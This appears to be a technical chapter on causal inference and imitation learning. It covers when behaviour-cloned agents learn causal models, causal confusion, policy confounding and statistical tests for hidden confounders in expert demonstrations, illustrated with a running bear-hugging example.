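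The observer can use the same trick to find causes. Suppose the switch moves to 0.889 when the observer sets the season to spring and to 0.381 when the observer sets it to autumn. Then grizzlies make up 30 per cent of bears in spring and 70 per cent in autumn, so the season influences the proportion of grizzlies. In the full proof, the observer varies each possible cause of a variable while holding the others fixed.

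"Learned" here means only that the agent's policies, taken together, contain the same information as a causal model. The agent may not store anything resembling a diagram.

Matching an expert in one forest corresponds to a single value of q. At q = 1 the agent stays at home, from which an observer can infer only that more than 27 per cent of the bears are grizzlies. An agent that always stays at home would also match the best policy at q = 1, but would have a regret of 0.4 in a forest of teddies. Good performance on the expert's distribution therefore does not meet the theorem's first premise.

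Richens and Everitt also conclude that if the available data do not determine the causal model, no training method can guarantee low regret under all these changes. Suppose an agent has learned exactly how often a disease and a symptom occur together. A drug that removes the symptom will prevent the disease if the symptom causes the disease, but will leave the disease untouched if the disease causes the symptom. Both possibilities fit the records, but they call for different decisions once patients start taking the drug.

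The second premise excludes driving, robotics and most other tasks in which actions change the state of the world. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to these tasks, and according to the title of a later paper cited in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), it holds "even under mediation". *General agents contain world models* (2025) has a similar theorem for agents that can pursue many different goals in one environment. It finds that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. An agent that maximises only its immediate reward need not learn anything about how its actions change the world.

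### Imitators that copy the wrong cue

These theorems leave open what imitators learn in practice. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The rule "brake if the light is on" predicts the driver's actions very well in the recordings, but it is useless on the road because the light stays off until the car brakes. The same network drives well if the developers mask the dashboard, because it then has to respond to pedestrians.

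*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* connects this failure with self-delusion by treating the hazard on the road as a hidden confounder that makes the expert brake, which turns on the light. But in de Haan and colleagues' example the pedestrian is visible, so the network had the information it needed. Its training did not favor the cause of braking over the effect.

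The researchers reproduced the problem in five simulated tasks, including three Atari games, by showing some imitators the expert's previous action. In the games, it appeared as a small symbol on the screen. All the imitators predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward as those that didn't, or never reached it. In Pong, the imitator that saw the previous action predicted the expert's actions more accurately but played worse than the one that didn't.

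De Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in another team's driving simulations. An imitator that received the car's recent trajectory predicted held-out data better than one that did not, with a lower perplexity (0.834 compared with 0.989). But it averaged more collisions (6.49 compared with 3.38), although both collision counts varied widely.

Their repair needs more than the original demonstrations. They trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then tried different subsets in the environment and kept the one that earned the most reward. In two of the simpler tasks, this search found the true causes of the expert's actions in tens of episodes. Asking the expert for advice also helped in those two tasks, but not in the Atari games.

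The problem still occurs in robots. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) tested a robot policy that normally acts on a selected part of what it sees. When the policy received everything, it succeeded only 2 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that irrelevant information was partly to blame, but also that the policy had little training with complete inputs. If the lack of training was the main reason, the figure reflects their training procedure more than any general weakness of imitation. *GABRIL* (2025) adds records of where people look and uses them to steer the imitator's attention.

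In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a real robot has to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lies on top. In the demonstrations, each motion occurred more often with one background colour. The tests all used a white background, which usually went with horizontal pulls. A method called Cupid traced the robot's failures to demonstrations of horizontal pulls against white. After the researchers rebalanced the data, the robot succeeded 84 per cent of the time. Rebalancing would have been impossible if every white background had come with a horizontal pull, because there would have been no counterexamples to give more weight to.

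### Correlations of the agent's own making

An agent's own behaviour can create misleading cues. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. In their main example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and must reach the goal of the same colour. It learns to take the upper path after one signal and the lower path after the other. From then on its location reveals the signal, so it can forget the signal and still reach the right goal. If a patch of ice makes it slide from one path to the other, it heads for the wrong goal.

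Their definition uses the do-operator: a summary of the agent's situation is confounded by its policy if observing that summary and setting it lead to different predictions of reward or of what happens next. For example, the reward is always 1 when the agent reaches the green goal under its usual policy, but it is 1 or −1, depending on the signal, if someone places the agent there.

Likewise, the honey in the bear expert's backpack indicates a teddy only if whoever packed it had heard the forecast.

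Suau and colleagues studied agents that learn from reward rather than imitation, but a clone trained on the maze agent's routes would see the same correlation between location and signal. They ran two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, ten times each in three small grid worlds. PPO learns only from its latest policy's behaviour. Its performance on altered versions of the tasks improved at first, then fell as it settled on a fixed route. DQN also learns from stored experience of older policies, and it kept performing optimally. When they cut DQN's stored experience in the maze from 100,000 steps to 10,000, its performance fell too, unless it continued to take random actions 10 per cent of the time. Overriding 20 per cent of PPO's actions at random protected it in the maze, but this kind of noise was not enough in a task with a key and a door.

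Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, uses that task to explain how the habit forms. The agent must fetch a key from one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. Suppose that its summary of the situation includes only its location. The table shows what happens just before the door as the policy improves:

| Chance of taking the best action | Chance of having the key | Value of moving to the door with the key | Advantage with the key | Advantage without the key |
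|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 1 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 1 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

An action's advantage is its value minus the average value at that location. An agent that learns from raw values is pushed just as strongly toward the door on every visit with the key, and visits without the key become too rare to affect what it learns. Using advantages shrinks the updates for common cases and keeps them large for rare exceptions. In experiments, agents trained on advantages kept using the key and coped with unfamiliar starting points, while agents trained on raw values did not.

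PPO's earlier failure is puzzling because PPO normally uses advantages too. Suau suggests that the cause is a common step that rescales the advantages in each batch, and found that this step removed the benefit. The evidence comes from the same three grid worlds, and Suau does not claim that advantages guarantee a causal representation. Behaviour cloning cannot use this correction because it learns without utilities.

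### Demonstrations that contain experiments

Better data can help more directly. Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, considers groups of agents whose hidden intentions influence what they do. A model trained on their behaviour might learn that a car should accelerate because the car beside it moves, when the real reason is a green light. If every agent always follows a fixed rule, the recordings cannot separate the laws of the environment from the agents' intentions. Ghosh therefore replaces each expert's policy with a mixture:

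(1 − σ) · expert policy + σ · random action

In three coordination tasks, errors in the recovered causal structure fell steadily as σ increased, and the error in predicting the results of adversarial policies fell by a factor of up to 100. A bound on the error in evaluating new policies shrinks in proportion to 1/√σ. Ghosh also compared 1,240 trained models and found that, once σ was taken into account, those with more accurate causal diagrams did not make better predictions. A network without a diagram did equally well on the same data, although a diagram helped when agents saw only part of the scene or entered new layouts. So the variety of actions accounted for most of the improvement.

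The perfect bear expert never hugs a grizzly. If the expert instead acted at random with probability σ = 0.1, choosing equally between hugging and running, a thousand visits would include about 25 grizzly hugs, enough to show that they are harmful. The expert's average utility would fall from 0.5 to 0.4625. The expert has to agree to act randomly, so the method cannot help with existing recordings.

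In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether an agent could learn to experiment by watching experts do it. Their simplest environment has five variables, A to E, with a new causal diagram in each episode. The expert sets each variable in turn and observes the results. It then learns which variable to maximise and uses those results to choose the best intervention. The researchers trained an agent to copy the expert's actions, with no reward and no practice of its own.

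In training, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the hardest test, setting D was the best way to increase E. The agent performed its five experiments, discovered that D influenced E, and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the optimal ones more often than those of simpler rules, such as repeating whichever experiment had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. It had to intervene during the test, because observing the variables was not enough.

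With ten variables, of which only five mattered in any episode, the agent also learned to experiment only on the relevant ones, even for combinations it had never seen. The environments were small, with few possible experiments, and the agent had an unlimited supply of fresh demonstrations.

Self-delusion does not arise in the five-variable task because the expert has no private information. The expert learns the diagram from experiments whose results the imitator also sees, much as the Bayesian teacher in the flight experiments had only the information its student had. An expert that already knew the diagram would skip the experiments, leaving its imitator with nothing to base its later choices on.

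Verbal explanations can provide information that actions leave out. In another task, the rewarding object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so the demonstrations could not show which difference mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations about one of these features, such as shape, later chose the object that was unique in that feature.

Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. Its prompt contained four example experiments in which only two of the three features were ever the important one. The model could still find out when the third was important, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. Text on the internet describes many experiments and their results, so even a model trained passively on it learns from data that are not purely observational. The researchers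 still expect models that also train by acting to develop more robust causal strategies.

### What behaviour in one environment reveals about another

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) call an agent grounded if, unlike these imitators, it has learned exactly what each of its actions does in its training environment. They show that an observer who knows all of a grounded agent's choices there, and their results, may still be unable to predict what it will choose elsewhere.

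In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart in advance. In training, types 1 and 4 have a certain blood pressure, Z = 1. The AI will then treat people who take a second drug that gives everyone this blood pressure. The table shows who recovers in two models of the world:

| Patient type | Z in training | In training, on 0 / on 1 | With second drug, first model | With second drug, second model |
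|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Recovery rate | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

The models match on everything that happens in training, where treatment 1 is better. With the second drug, treatment 1 is better in the first model, but treatment 0 is better in the second. The AI may have learned either model, and no one can tell which from its behaviour in training.

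The observer can still put worst-case bounds on the recovery rates, using the same reasoning as for the blind hug. The drug changes nothing for the 40 per cent of patients who already have Z = 1. Half of them recover on treatment 0 and all of them on treatment 1, which contributes 0.2 and 0.4 to the two recovery rates. The other 60 per cent could all recover or all fail to recover, so the recovery rate is between 0.2 and 0.8 on treatment 0 and between 0.4 and 1 on treatment 1. Treatment 1's recovery rate minus treatment 0's is therefore between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Because this difference could be negative or positive, the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

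To rule out an action d*, the observer needs another action d whose worst case is better than the best case for d*. For utilities between 0 and 1 and an agent that sees nothing before it acts, the condition is

P_d(z) · E_d[Y | z] > P_{d*}(z) · E_{d*}[Y | z] + 1 − P_{d*}(z)

where z is the value that the change imposes and the subscripts mark the action taken in training. Bellot and colleagues prove that this condition is exact. If no alternative d satisfies it, some model that fits the training data makes d* the best choice. They give a longer version for agents that see some of the circumstances first.

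If the action does not affect Z, as in the example, the condition is that the difference between the two success rates at z, multiplied by P(z), must exceed 1 − P(z). Success rates can differ by at most 1, so P(z) must be more than a half. In the example P(z) is 0.4, so no pattern of recoveries could have made the AI predictable. With the same success rates of 100 and 50 per cent, the observer could rule out treatment 0 if more than two thirds of the training patients had Z = 1.

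Several changes to the assumptions affect the bounds:

| What the observer knows | Lower bound, 1 over 0 | Lower bound, 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's model matches training exactly | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total variation | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues a proxy that is met in at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| A mechanism has changed, but not how | −1 | −1 |

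Watching the agent in several environments can narrow the range. This fits with the theorem about adaptable agents, which assumes the observer knows what the agent would do under every mixture of local interventions.

Imitators may be harder to predict than the AI in this example. Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent chooses whatever maximises utility according to its internal model, but a behaviour-cloned agent may not be maximising anything. They also assume positivity for every action, which a deterministic expert violates. As in the proof from *AnyGoal*, a model trained on such an expert may ignore actions altogether.

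### Knowing an effect and knowing how to find it

Lampinen and colleagues' agent exploited an influence of D on E that its training data never contained. This is consistent with these limits because the agent had learned how to experiment and use the results, and it discovered the influence through five experiments in the new environment. According to Richens and Everitt, if a learning method that receives new data after a change does well in every changed environment, the causal model must be recoverable from the training data and the new data together.

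Suppose demonstrations come from many forests with different kinds of bear. In each forest, the expert hugs the first bear of every kind, and afterwards hugs only the kinds that proved friendly. An imitator could learn this routine and use it in a forest with polar bears. If hugging a polar bear is always worth 1 or always −0.5, the imitator loses at most 0.5 by testing, and every later decision about polar bears is correct. A clone of the usual bear expert would not learn this routine, because that expert could already tell which bears were dangerous and did not need to test them. The routine also doesn't help an imitator that will meet only one polar bear, because it will have no later chance to use what it learns.

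## Can the assumptions be tested on demonstrations alone?

Calculating a new policy's value from an expert's log requires an assumption about hidden confounders: that there are none, or that they act only in certain places. The game with the prize and the frog shows that a log cannot, in general, confirm such an assumption. Compare the informed expert with an expert who tosses a coin to choose between two boxes that both always hold a prize:

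| | Expert knows where the prize is | Both boxes always hold a prize |
|---|---|---|
| P(a) for each box | ½ | ½ |
| P(prize given a) | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden confounder | the prize's location | none |
| P(prize given do(a)) | ½ | 1 |

The two models generate the same records with the same probabilities, so any test that uses only the records gives a positive result equally often in both. A test that wrongly reports a hidden confounder in 5 per cent of logs from the second model will also detect the real one in only 5 per cent of logs from the first.

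As with the clinic's log, more records would not help. *Asymptotic emergence of statistically supported false causal interpretation under unmeasured confounding* (2026) describes the same problem in observational research generally, where measuring more variables, and measuring them more precisely, doesn't help while the confounder is still missing. The analysis makes the assumption that nothing is missing neither more nor less reasonable.

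### The causal hierarchy theorem

The chapter *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* generalises this example. It sorts questions into three layers:

- Layer 1 is about what happens when nobody intervenes, such as P(prize | a).
- Layer 2 is about interventions, such as P(prize | do(a)).
- Layer 3 is about counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who died untreated would have survived with treatment.

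For a given model, a higher layer collapses to a lower one if every model that has the same recorded variables and agrees with it on the lower layer also agrees with it on the higher one. By the causal hierarchy theorem, the set of models in which any layer collapses has measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has probability zero of being in it. The theorem applies to models without causal loops that have finitely many recorded variables, each with finitely many values.

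Layer 2 never collapses to layer 1. For every model, there is another that generates the same data but implies a different effect for some intervention. If the recorded variables depend on one another at all, we can build this second model by adding a hidden factor that alone determines all their values. In the second model, intervening on one variable changes none of the others.

This works even for the forest log that records the bear. Suppose a hidden variable determines the bear, the action and the utility before each visit. On 45 per cent of visits it produces a teddy, a hug and a utility of 1, on 5 per cent a grizzly, a hug and a utility of −0.5, and on the rest an escape and a utility of 0. This model reproduces the log perfectly, but in it the action does not affect utility, so always hugging and always running are both worth 0.425. Back-door adjustment gives 0.25 for always hugging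 and 0 for always running because its diagram excludes the hidden variable.

If the recorded variables are independent, the rival model must contain an effect that doesn't show up in the data. In the chapter's example, half of patients take a treatment and half recover, with no correlation between the two. These data fit a model in which the treatment does nothing, but they also fit one in which giving it to everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50 to 75 per cent, because the patients it would help never take it.

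Causal inference is still possible under the theorem. The theorem covers models with every possible diagram, and assuming a particular diagram excludes many of those models. However, the knowledge needed to draw the diagram has to come from somewhere other than layer 1 data.

Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove that no assumption strong enough to determine counterfactuals from experimental results is statistically verifiable, even if we know the order in which the variables occur. Roughly, a hypothesis is statistically verifiable if some test is nearly certain to accept it, given enough data, when it is true and seldom accepts it when it is false. The two boxes show the same problem when the data are observations and the question is about an intervention.

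### What a log can refute

A log can provide evidence against some of these assumptions, but it cannot verify them. Positivity is the easiest to check. A single recorded grizzly hug proves that the expert sometimes hugs grizzlies. Finding no hugs is weaker evidence, because at 95 per cent confidence the expert's true rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent after 500 grizzlies, or 14 per cent after 20. With a continuous measurement such as age, hardly any two cases match exactly, so the check also has to assume that the expert treats similar cases alike.

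The check covers only recorded circumstances. If the log doesn't record which bear was there, a perfect expert's thousand visits show 500 hugs and 500 escapes, which looks like ample evidence on both actions even though the expert never hugged a grizzly.

Some diagrams imply that certain variables are independent. Suppose an analyst of the foggy forest believes that an attempted hug affects utility only through contact with the bear, and that there is no hidden confounder. The diagram is then A → M → Y, and utility must be independent of the attempt once we know whether there was contact. But in the log, average utility when there was contact was 0.85 after an attempted hug and −0.35 after an attempt to run, which refutes the diagram.

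The failed test does not show how to repair the diagram. Adding a hidden confounder of the attempt and utility gives the front-door diagram, in which an attempted hug is worth 0.20. If the analyst instead adds a direct arrow from the attempt to utility, an attempted hug is worth 0.68. Every possible log of these three variables fits both repaired diagrams, so no further test on those variables can show which repair is correct.

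Other diagrams imply no independences among the recorded variables but do imply inequalities. Pearl (2013), in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables*, a 1995 paper reposted that year, derives one for instruments. If z is a valid instrument, then for every action a

Σ_y max_z P(a, y | z) ≤ 1

In the example of the ranger's dares, the expert hugs on 80 per cent of visits after heads. Suppose the shouting annoys the bears so much that all these hugs go badly. If the dare affected utility only through the expert's action, at least 80 per cent of bears would have to respond badly to a hug. But after tails, 45 per cent of visits end in a good hug, so at least 45 per cent of bears respond well. These shares add up to 125 per cent, so the instrument cannot be valid.

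The inequality can't detect milder annoyance, because it fails only if the dare spoils more than half of the hugs with teddies. If the dare spoils 45 per cent of them, the log still satisfies the inequality, but combining the worst-case bounds from heads and tails puts the value of a blind hug between 0.175 and 0.2125, below the true value without a dare of 0.25.

### Auditing the expert's information

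Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, test whether experts use relevant information that the records omit. If they don't, then among cases with identical records, an expert's judgements should be unrelated to the outcomes. The test has four steps:

1. Pair cases whose recorded features are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the errors in the expert's judgements.
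3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two judgements, then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and see how often swapping does at least as well as the expert did.

If swapping almost always adds errors, the expert could tell the paired cases apart. When the two cases in each pair have identical recorded features, the false alarm rate stays at the chosen level, apart from a small correction for the limited number of repetitions. Differences within pairs can raise that rate, so the test also assumes that the expert's judgements do not depend on very fine differences in the recorded features.

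Alur and colleagues applied this to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, whose recorded features were the nine used by a standard risk score. They treated a decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need urgent intervention, die within 30 days, or return after being sent home.

Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical features, swapping the two patients' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2. Swapping made no difference in the other 956 pairs because the two patients had either the same decision or the same outcome. None of the 1,000 simulated sets of swaps did as well as the physicians' actual decisions, which is strong evidence that the physicians knew something the nine features did not capture. With only 100 pairs, swapping would have added errors in 5 and removed them in 1, giving a p-value of 0.061, so a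 smaller study could easily have missed the effect.

The physicians did not have to be more accurate than the score to pass this test. Their decisions were right for 55 per cent of patients, compared with 79 per cent for a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7. (The rule missed 27 per cent of the serious cases, though, and the physicians missed about 1 per cent.)

Alur and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not allow for decisions that affect the outcome. If a stay in hospital prevented a serious bleed, the audit would count the admission as a mistake. This limitation rules out the test for most demonstrations, because their actions are meant to affect utility. For example, if a visitor hugs bears at random, and the average utility is 0.25 for hugs and 0 for escapes, then action and utility are related even though the visitor knows nothing about the bears.

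One way around this is to replace utility with a pseudo-outcome, which is a variable the action cannot affect. Liu and Xie (2025), in *When Is Causal Inference Possible?*, note that statisticians have used pseudo-outcomes since the 1980s. In the forest, microphones picked up a growl before 27 per cent of the expert's hugs and 83 per cent of the escapes. If a visitor had chosen at random, growls would have preceded about 55 per cent of both hugs and escapes, so the expert's choice was related to the type of bear.

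Even then, a relationship does not prove that the expert was aware of the hidden factor, because noise that nobody sees, like that in the model of Shao and colleagues, could produce the same relationship.

### Several experts with different habits

Logs from several experts can also be compared with each other. Suppose a lottery sends either the usual expert or the less skilled one into the forest, and the log records who went but not which type of bear they met. The usual expert's hugs average 0.85 and the other's 0.625. If there were no hidden confounder and a hug worked equally well whoever gave it, these averages would be the same. When the log does record the type of bear, the two experts' averages are the same within each type.

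Huber and Kueck (2022), in *Testing the identification of causal effects in observational data*, turn this idea into a formal test. They use a suspected instrument, which here is the expert's identity. If it is independent of utility given the action and the recorded circumstances, two conclusions follow together: the action has no hidden confounder, and the instrument is valid. This requires that

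- the expert's identity is related to the action;
- utility does not influence the earlier variables, and the action does not influence the recorded circumstances or who the expert is;
- each expert sometimes takes each action in all recorded circumstances;
- faithfulness holds, meaning that variables are independent only if the diagram d-separates them.

When the test rejects, it doesn't show which conclusion is wrong. It might reject because the less skilled expert gives worse hugs. Huber and Kueck faced this ambiguity when they used American census data to study whether having a third child affects mothers' employment. Their suspected instrument was whether the first two children were of the same sex, since parents often want one of each. The test rejected, which could mean that family size had a hidden confounder, that the children's sexes affected employment in some other way, or both.

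Comparing experts who act equally often can also be informative. Suppose the lottery sometimes sends a novice who hugs half of all bears at random. The usual expert also hugs half of them but averages 0.425 per visit, compared with the novice's 0.125. If the lottery was fair and the choice of visitor affects the outcome only through the action, the two must be hugging different bears. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a manual for studies of decision-makers such as judges, describes this comparison as a test of monotonicity, the assumption that a more lenient judge is lenient in every case where a stricter one would be. It warns that a rejection could equally mean that assignment was unfair or that the judge affected the outcome other than through the decision.

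Data from several experts can also narrow the range of possible answers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the random assignment of experts as an instrument, like the ranger's coin. The worst-case range for a blind hug is 0.175 to 0.925 from the usual expert's log and −0.05 to 0.85 from the less skilled expert's log, and the two overlap from 0.175 to 0.85. If two such ranges did not overlap, at least one of the assumptions behind them would be false.

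### Several environments

In *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, Karlsson and Krijthe (2025) use data from several places, such as hospitals or schools. They assume that how people choose actions and how outcomes respond vary independently from place to place. A hidden confounder can make the two appear to vary together.

For example, suppose the usual expert visits forests with different proportions of grizzlies and always hugs 90 per cent of teddies and 10 per cent of grizzlies. If the logs omit the bears, they give these averages:

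| Grizzlies in the forest | Visits with a hug | Average utility of recorded hugs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 74% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 26% | 0.54 |

Hugging appears to work better in forests where the expert hugs more. If the logs recorded the type of bear, they would show that, for each type, the hugging rate and the utility of a hug are the same in every forest.

In each environment, the method fits one model that predicts the action from the recorded circumstances, and another that predicts the outcome from the circumstances and the action. It then tests whether the two models' parameters vary together across environments. To find out how much they would vary together by chance, it repeatedly resamples the data, refits the models and shuffles which action model goes with which outcome model.

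For a class of linear models with normally distributed noise, Karlsson and Krijthe prove that this dependence exists exactly when there is a hidden confounder. How people choose actions or how the confounder is distributed must also vary between environments. If only the outcome's response varies, the test cannot detect the confounder.

In simulations, adding environments improved detection faster than adding records to each environment. When the fitted models left out a curved relationship in the data, the false alarm rate rose above the intended 5 per cent. Making the models more flexible fixed this but made real confounders harder to detect. A further experiment used records of American twins, with birth states as environments and simulated treatments and outcomes. In that experiment, the method found hidden confounders more often than two alternatives did.

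A rejection could also mean that the mechanisms really do vary together, which is quite likely with expert demonstrations. Suppose bears respond better to hugs in some forests, and a ranger tells visitors so. Visitors will then hug more in those forests, even if no hidden factor affects any individual choice. Experts usually choose actions for their effects, so an independence assumption that is plausible for unrelated mechanisms may be wrong for an expert who has adapted to local conditions.

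*Detecting Unobserved Confounders* (2026) proposes a method that needs only one environment. The two boxes are also a single environment, so no such method can work for all models. The result depends on which models the method excludes in advance.

### Comparing the log with a randomised trial

A randomised trial assigns actions at random, so there is no hidden confounder. Liu and Xie therefore compare the effect estimated from a log with the effect estimated from a trial. They resample both data sets many times and calculate the difference between the two estimates each time. If the middle 95 per cent of these differences excludes zero, they conclude that the log has a hidden confounder or some other fault, such as adjustment for a variable that the action influenced.

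With simulated trials of 100 people and logs of 2,000, the test raised false alarms in 5.0 to 5.3 per cent of cases where the log had no confounding. They also tried it on data from an American experiment that randomly assigned pupils to small or regular classes. They kept 200 pupils as the trial and built a confounded log from the rest by selecting pupils according to their school's location, class size and test scores. The estimated benefits of small classes, in test points, were:

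| School location | Trial | Log | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 25.38 | 29.64 | no |
| Omitted | 24.65 | 41.39 | yes |

The size of the trial limits what the test can detect, however large the log. In the forest, the usual expert's hugs overstate the value of a blind hug by 0.60, which a trial with a few dozen hugs would reveal. But if the expert hugged 55 per cent of teddies and 45 per cent of grizzlies, the overstatement would be only 0.075. The trial would need about 780 hugs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, even with an unlimited log. A trial that large would estimate the value of a blind hug to within about 0.05 on its own, so the log would not be needed for that question. The log could still be useful for situations that the trial covers thinly.

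Liu and Xie derive a similar formula for linear models. It seems to show that the test's power does not depend on how strongly the hidden factor affects the outcome, because their calculation increases the other sources of variation in proportion to that effect. A stronger effect therefore makes the bias no easier to detect.

Two averages can also agree because errors cancel out. If estimates from the log put the value of hugging too high in spring and too low by the same amount in autumn, the averages may match, but the estimated value of a policy that depends on the season would still be wrong. Liu and Xie's test also assumes that the action has the same effect in the trial as in the log, which may be false if the two come from different places.

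### Looking for an adjustment set without a diagram

Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2026), in *Transportability without Graphs*, allow the trial and the log to come from different places. They combine a trial in the source with observations from the target and look for a set of recorded variables Z that solves two problems at once. Z has to block the back-door paths in the target's log, and it has to be s-admissible, so that the effect given Z is the same in both places. If Z does both, then

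P(y | do(a), z) in the source = P*(y | a, z) in the target

The researchers can estimate both sides, so they can compare them without knowing the diagram. For each candidate set, their algorithm calculates how well the target's log predicts the trial's results. It compares this with a model that ignores the log, and converts the comparison into a probability that the set is suitable. Starting from the empty set, it adds or removes one variable at a time until the prediction stops improving. If the best set's probability is below a threshold, such as one half, the algorithm gives no estimate.

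Lelova and colleagues prove that the search can ignore any variable that adds no information about the outcome once we know certain others. They also prove that, for variables with finitely many values, the probability tends to 1 for suitable sets and to 0 for all others as both data sets grow.

This result depends on an extra faithfulness assumption, that confounding in the target never exactly cancels the difference between the two places. Suppose a trial in the old forest finds that half of blind hugs go well, for an average of 0.25. In a new forest, 90 per cent of the bears are grizzlies, and the usual expert again hugs 90 per cent of teddies and 10 per cent of grizzlies. Out of 1,000 bears, the expert hugs 90 teddies and 90 grizzlies, so recorded hugs in the new forest also go well half the time. If neither data set records the type of bear, the algorithm will make no adjustment and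 estimate that blind hugs in the new forest average 0.25, when the true average is −0.35.

Lelova and colleagues tested the method on data from a marketing experiment, adding artificial bias that made the full set of variables unsuitable. When the bias affected 29 per cent of customers, the method rejected the full set in all 20 runs, even with 50 trial records. When it affected 15 per cent, the method rejected the set in only 5 of 20 runs with 50 records and 10 of 20 with 1,000. An existing test designed to find bias in small groups did better on this task. At most of its settings, it rejected the set in all 20 runs with 1,000 records.

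### What a passed test leaves open

Tests based on independence need faithfulness because a confounder's influence can cancel out in the data. Huber and Kueck argue that this happens only in very particular models. Ibeling and Icard cite a theorem that the unfaithful distributions for any fixed diagram have measure zero, which gives this view some support.

But some of these models are easy to imagine. Suppose the lottery chooses between the usual expert and a timid colleague who reasons the same way but runs away half the times the expert would hug. The colleague hugs 45 per cent of teddies and 5 per cent of grizzlies. Both experts' hugs average 0.85 and all their escapes earn 0, so the log passes Huber and Kueck's test even though it doesn't record the type of bear. The log still overstates the value of a blind hug by 0.60.

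The test can also fail in practice without an exact match. If the colleague hugs 6 per cent of grizzlies instead of 5, their hugs average about 0.824. An analyst would need about 4,900 hugs from each expert to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference from 0.85. The error that matters is more than twenty times as large as this difference of 0.026.

In finite samples, a test can also reject assumptions that hold. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) compares its own test with an earlier one that requires the analyst to choose a constant. The earlier test often rejected designs that satisfied every assumption when the constant was set to a smaller value, but seldom did so at larger values.

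Passing the test is informative only if the test would probably have failed had the assumption been badly wrong. One can roughly estimate the probability of such a failure by simulating the hidden confounder that seems most likely and running the test on the simulated data. Karlsson and Krijthe recommend using such tests to complement sensitivity analysis, such as the bounds based on Λ.

If the demonstrations don't record utility, we can run fewer checks. We can still check positivity, independences among the other variables, and whether the expert's choices are related to a variable like growls, but we can't test assumptions about what influences utility.

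The table sorts the main assumptions by what could refute them:

| Assumption | What could refute it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Refutable from demonstrations** | | |
| Positivity in recorded circumstances | A long run of cases in which the expert never takes an action | Rare actions may be missing by chance |
| An independence implied by the diagram | A clear dependence in the log | Several repaired diagrams may fit |
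| A valid instrument | A violation of Pearl's inequality | Moderate violations can pass |
| No hidden confounder, with several randomly assigned experts | Different utilities for the same action in the same recorded circumstances | The experts may differ in how well they carry out the action |
| No hidden confounder, with several environments | Choices and outcomes whose mechanisms vary together | Experts may have adapted to local conditions |
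| **Refutable only with further data** | | |
| No hidden confounder, with one expert and no other structure | A randomised trial | Small trials miss small biases |
| The front-door diagram with only action, contact and utility recorded | An experiment that sets the action | The experiment may be dangerous |
| The same effect in source and target | Experiments in both places | Averages can agree when effects in subgroups differ |
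| **Resting on knowledge of how the data arose** | | |
| No exact cancellation between influences | An account of how the experts decide | Near-cancellation also weakens tests |
| Independent variation of mechanisms across environments | An account of why practices differ between places | Experts often respond to expected outcomes |
| A limit Λ on the hidden factor's influence | Evidence about what the expert could see | The log cannot supply the number |
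| The meaning of an unrecorded utility | An account of what the expert was trying to achieve | Opposite utilities can fit the same choices |

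## What can be learned by running the imitator?

A behaviour-cloned imitator that cannot see the bear averages 0.125 per visit, compared with the expert's 0.425, but its log is better evidence about hugging. In a thousand visits it hugs about 250 teddies and 250 grizzlies, earning 250 − 125 = 125. Its average of 0.25 per hug is the correct value of a blind hug, whereas the expert's hugs averaged 0.85.

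Nothing about the bear influenced the clone's choice, so the bears it hugged are a fair sample. In the clone's log, E[Y | hug] therefore equals E[Y | do(hug)], even though nobody recorded which bear was there. Developers would need only about 36 hugs to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that a blind hug is worse than staying at home, which yields 0.6.

### What the builders know

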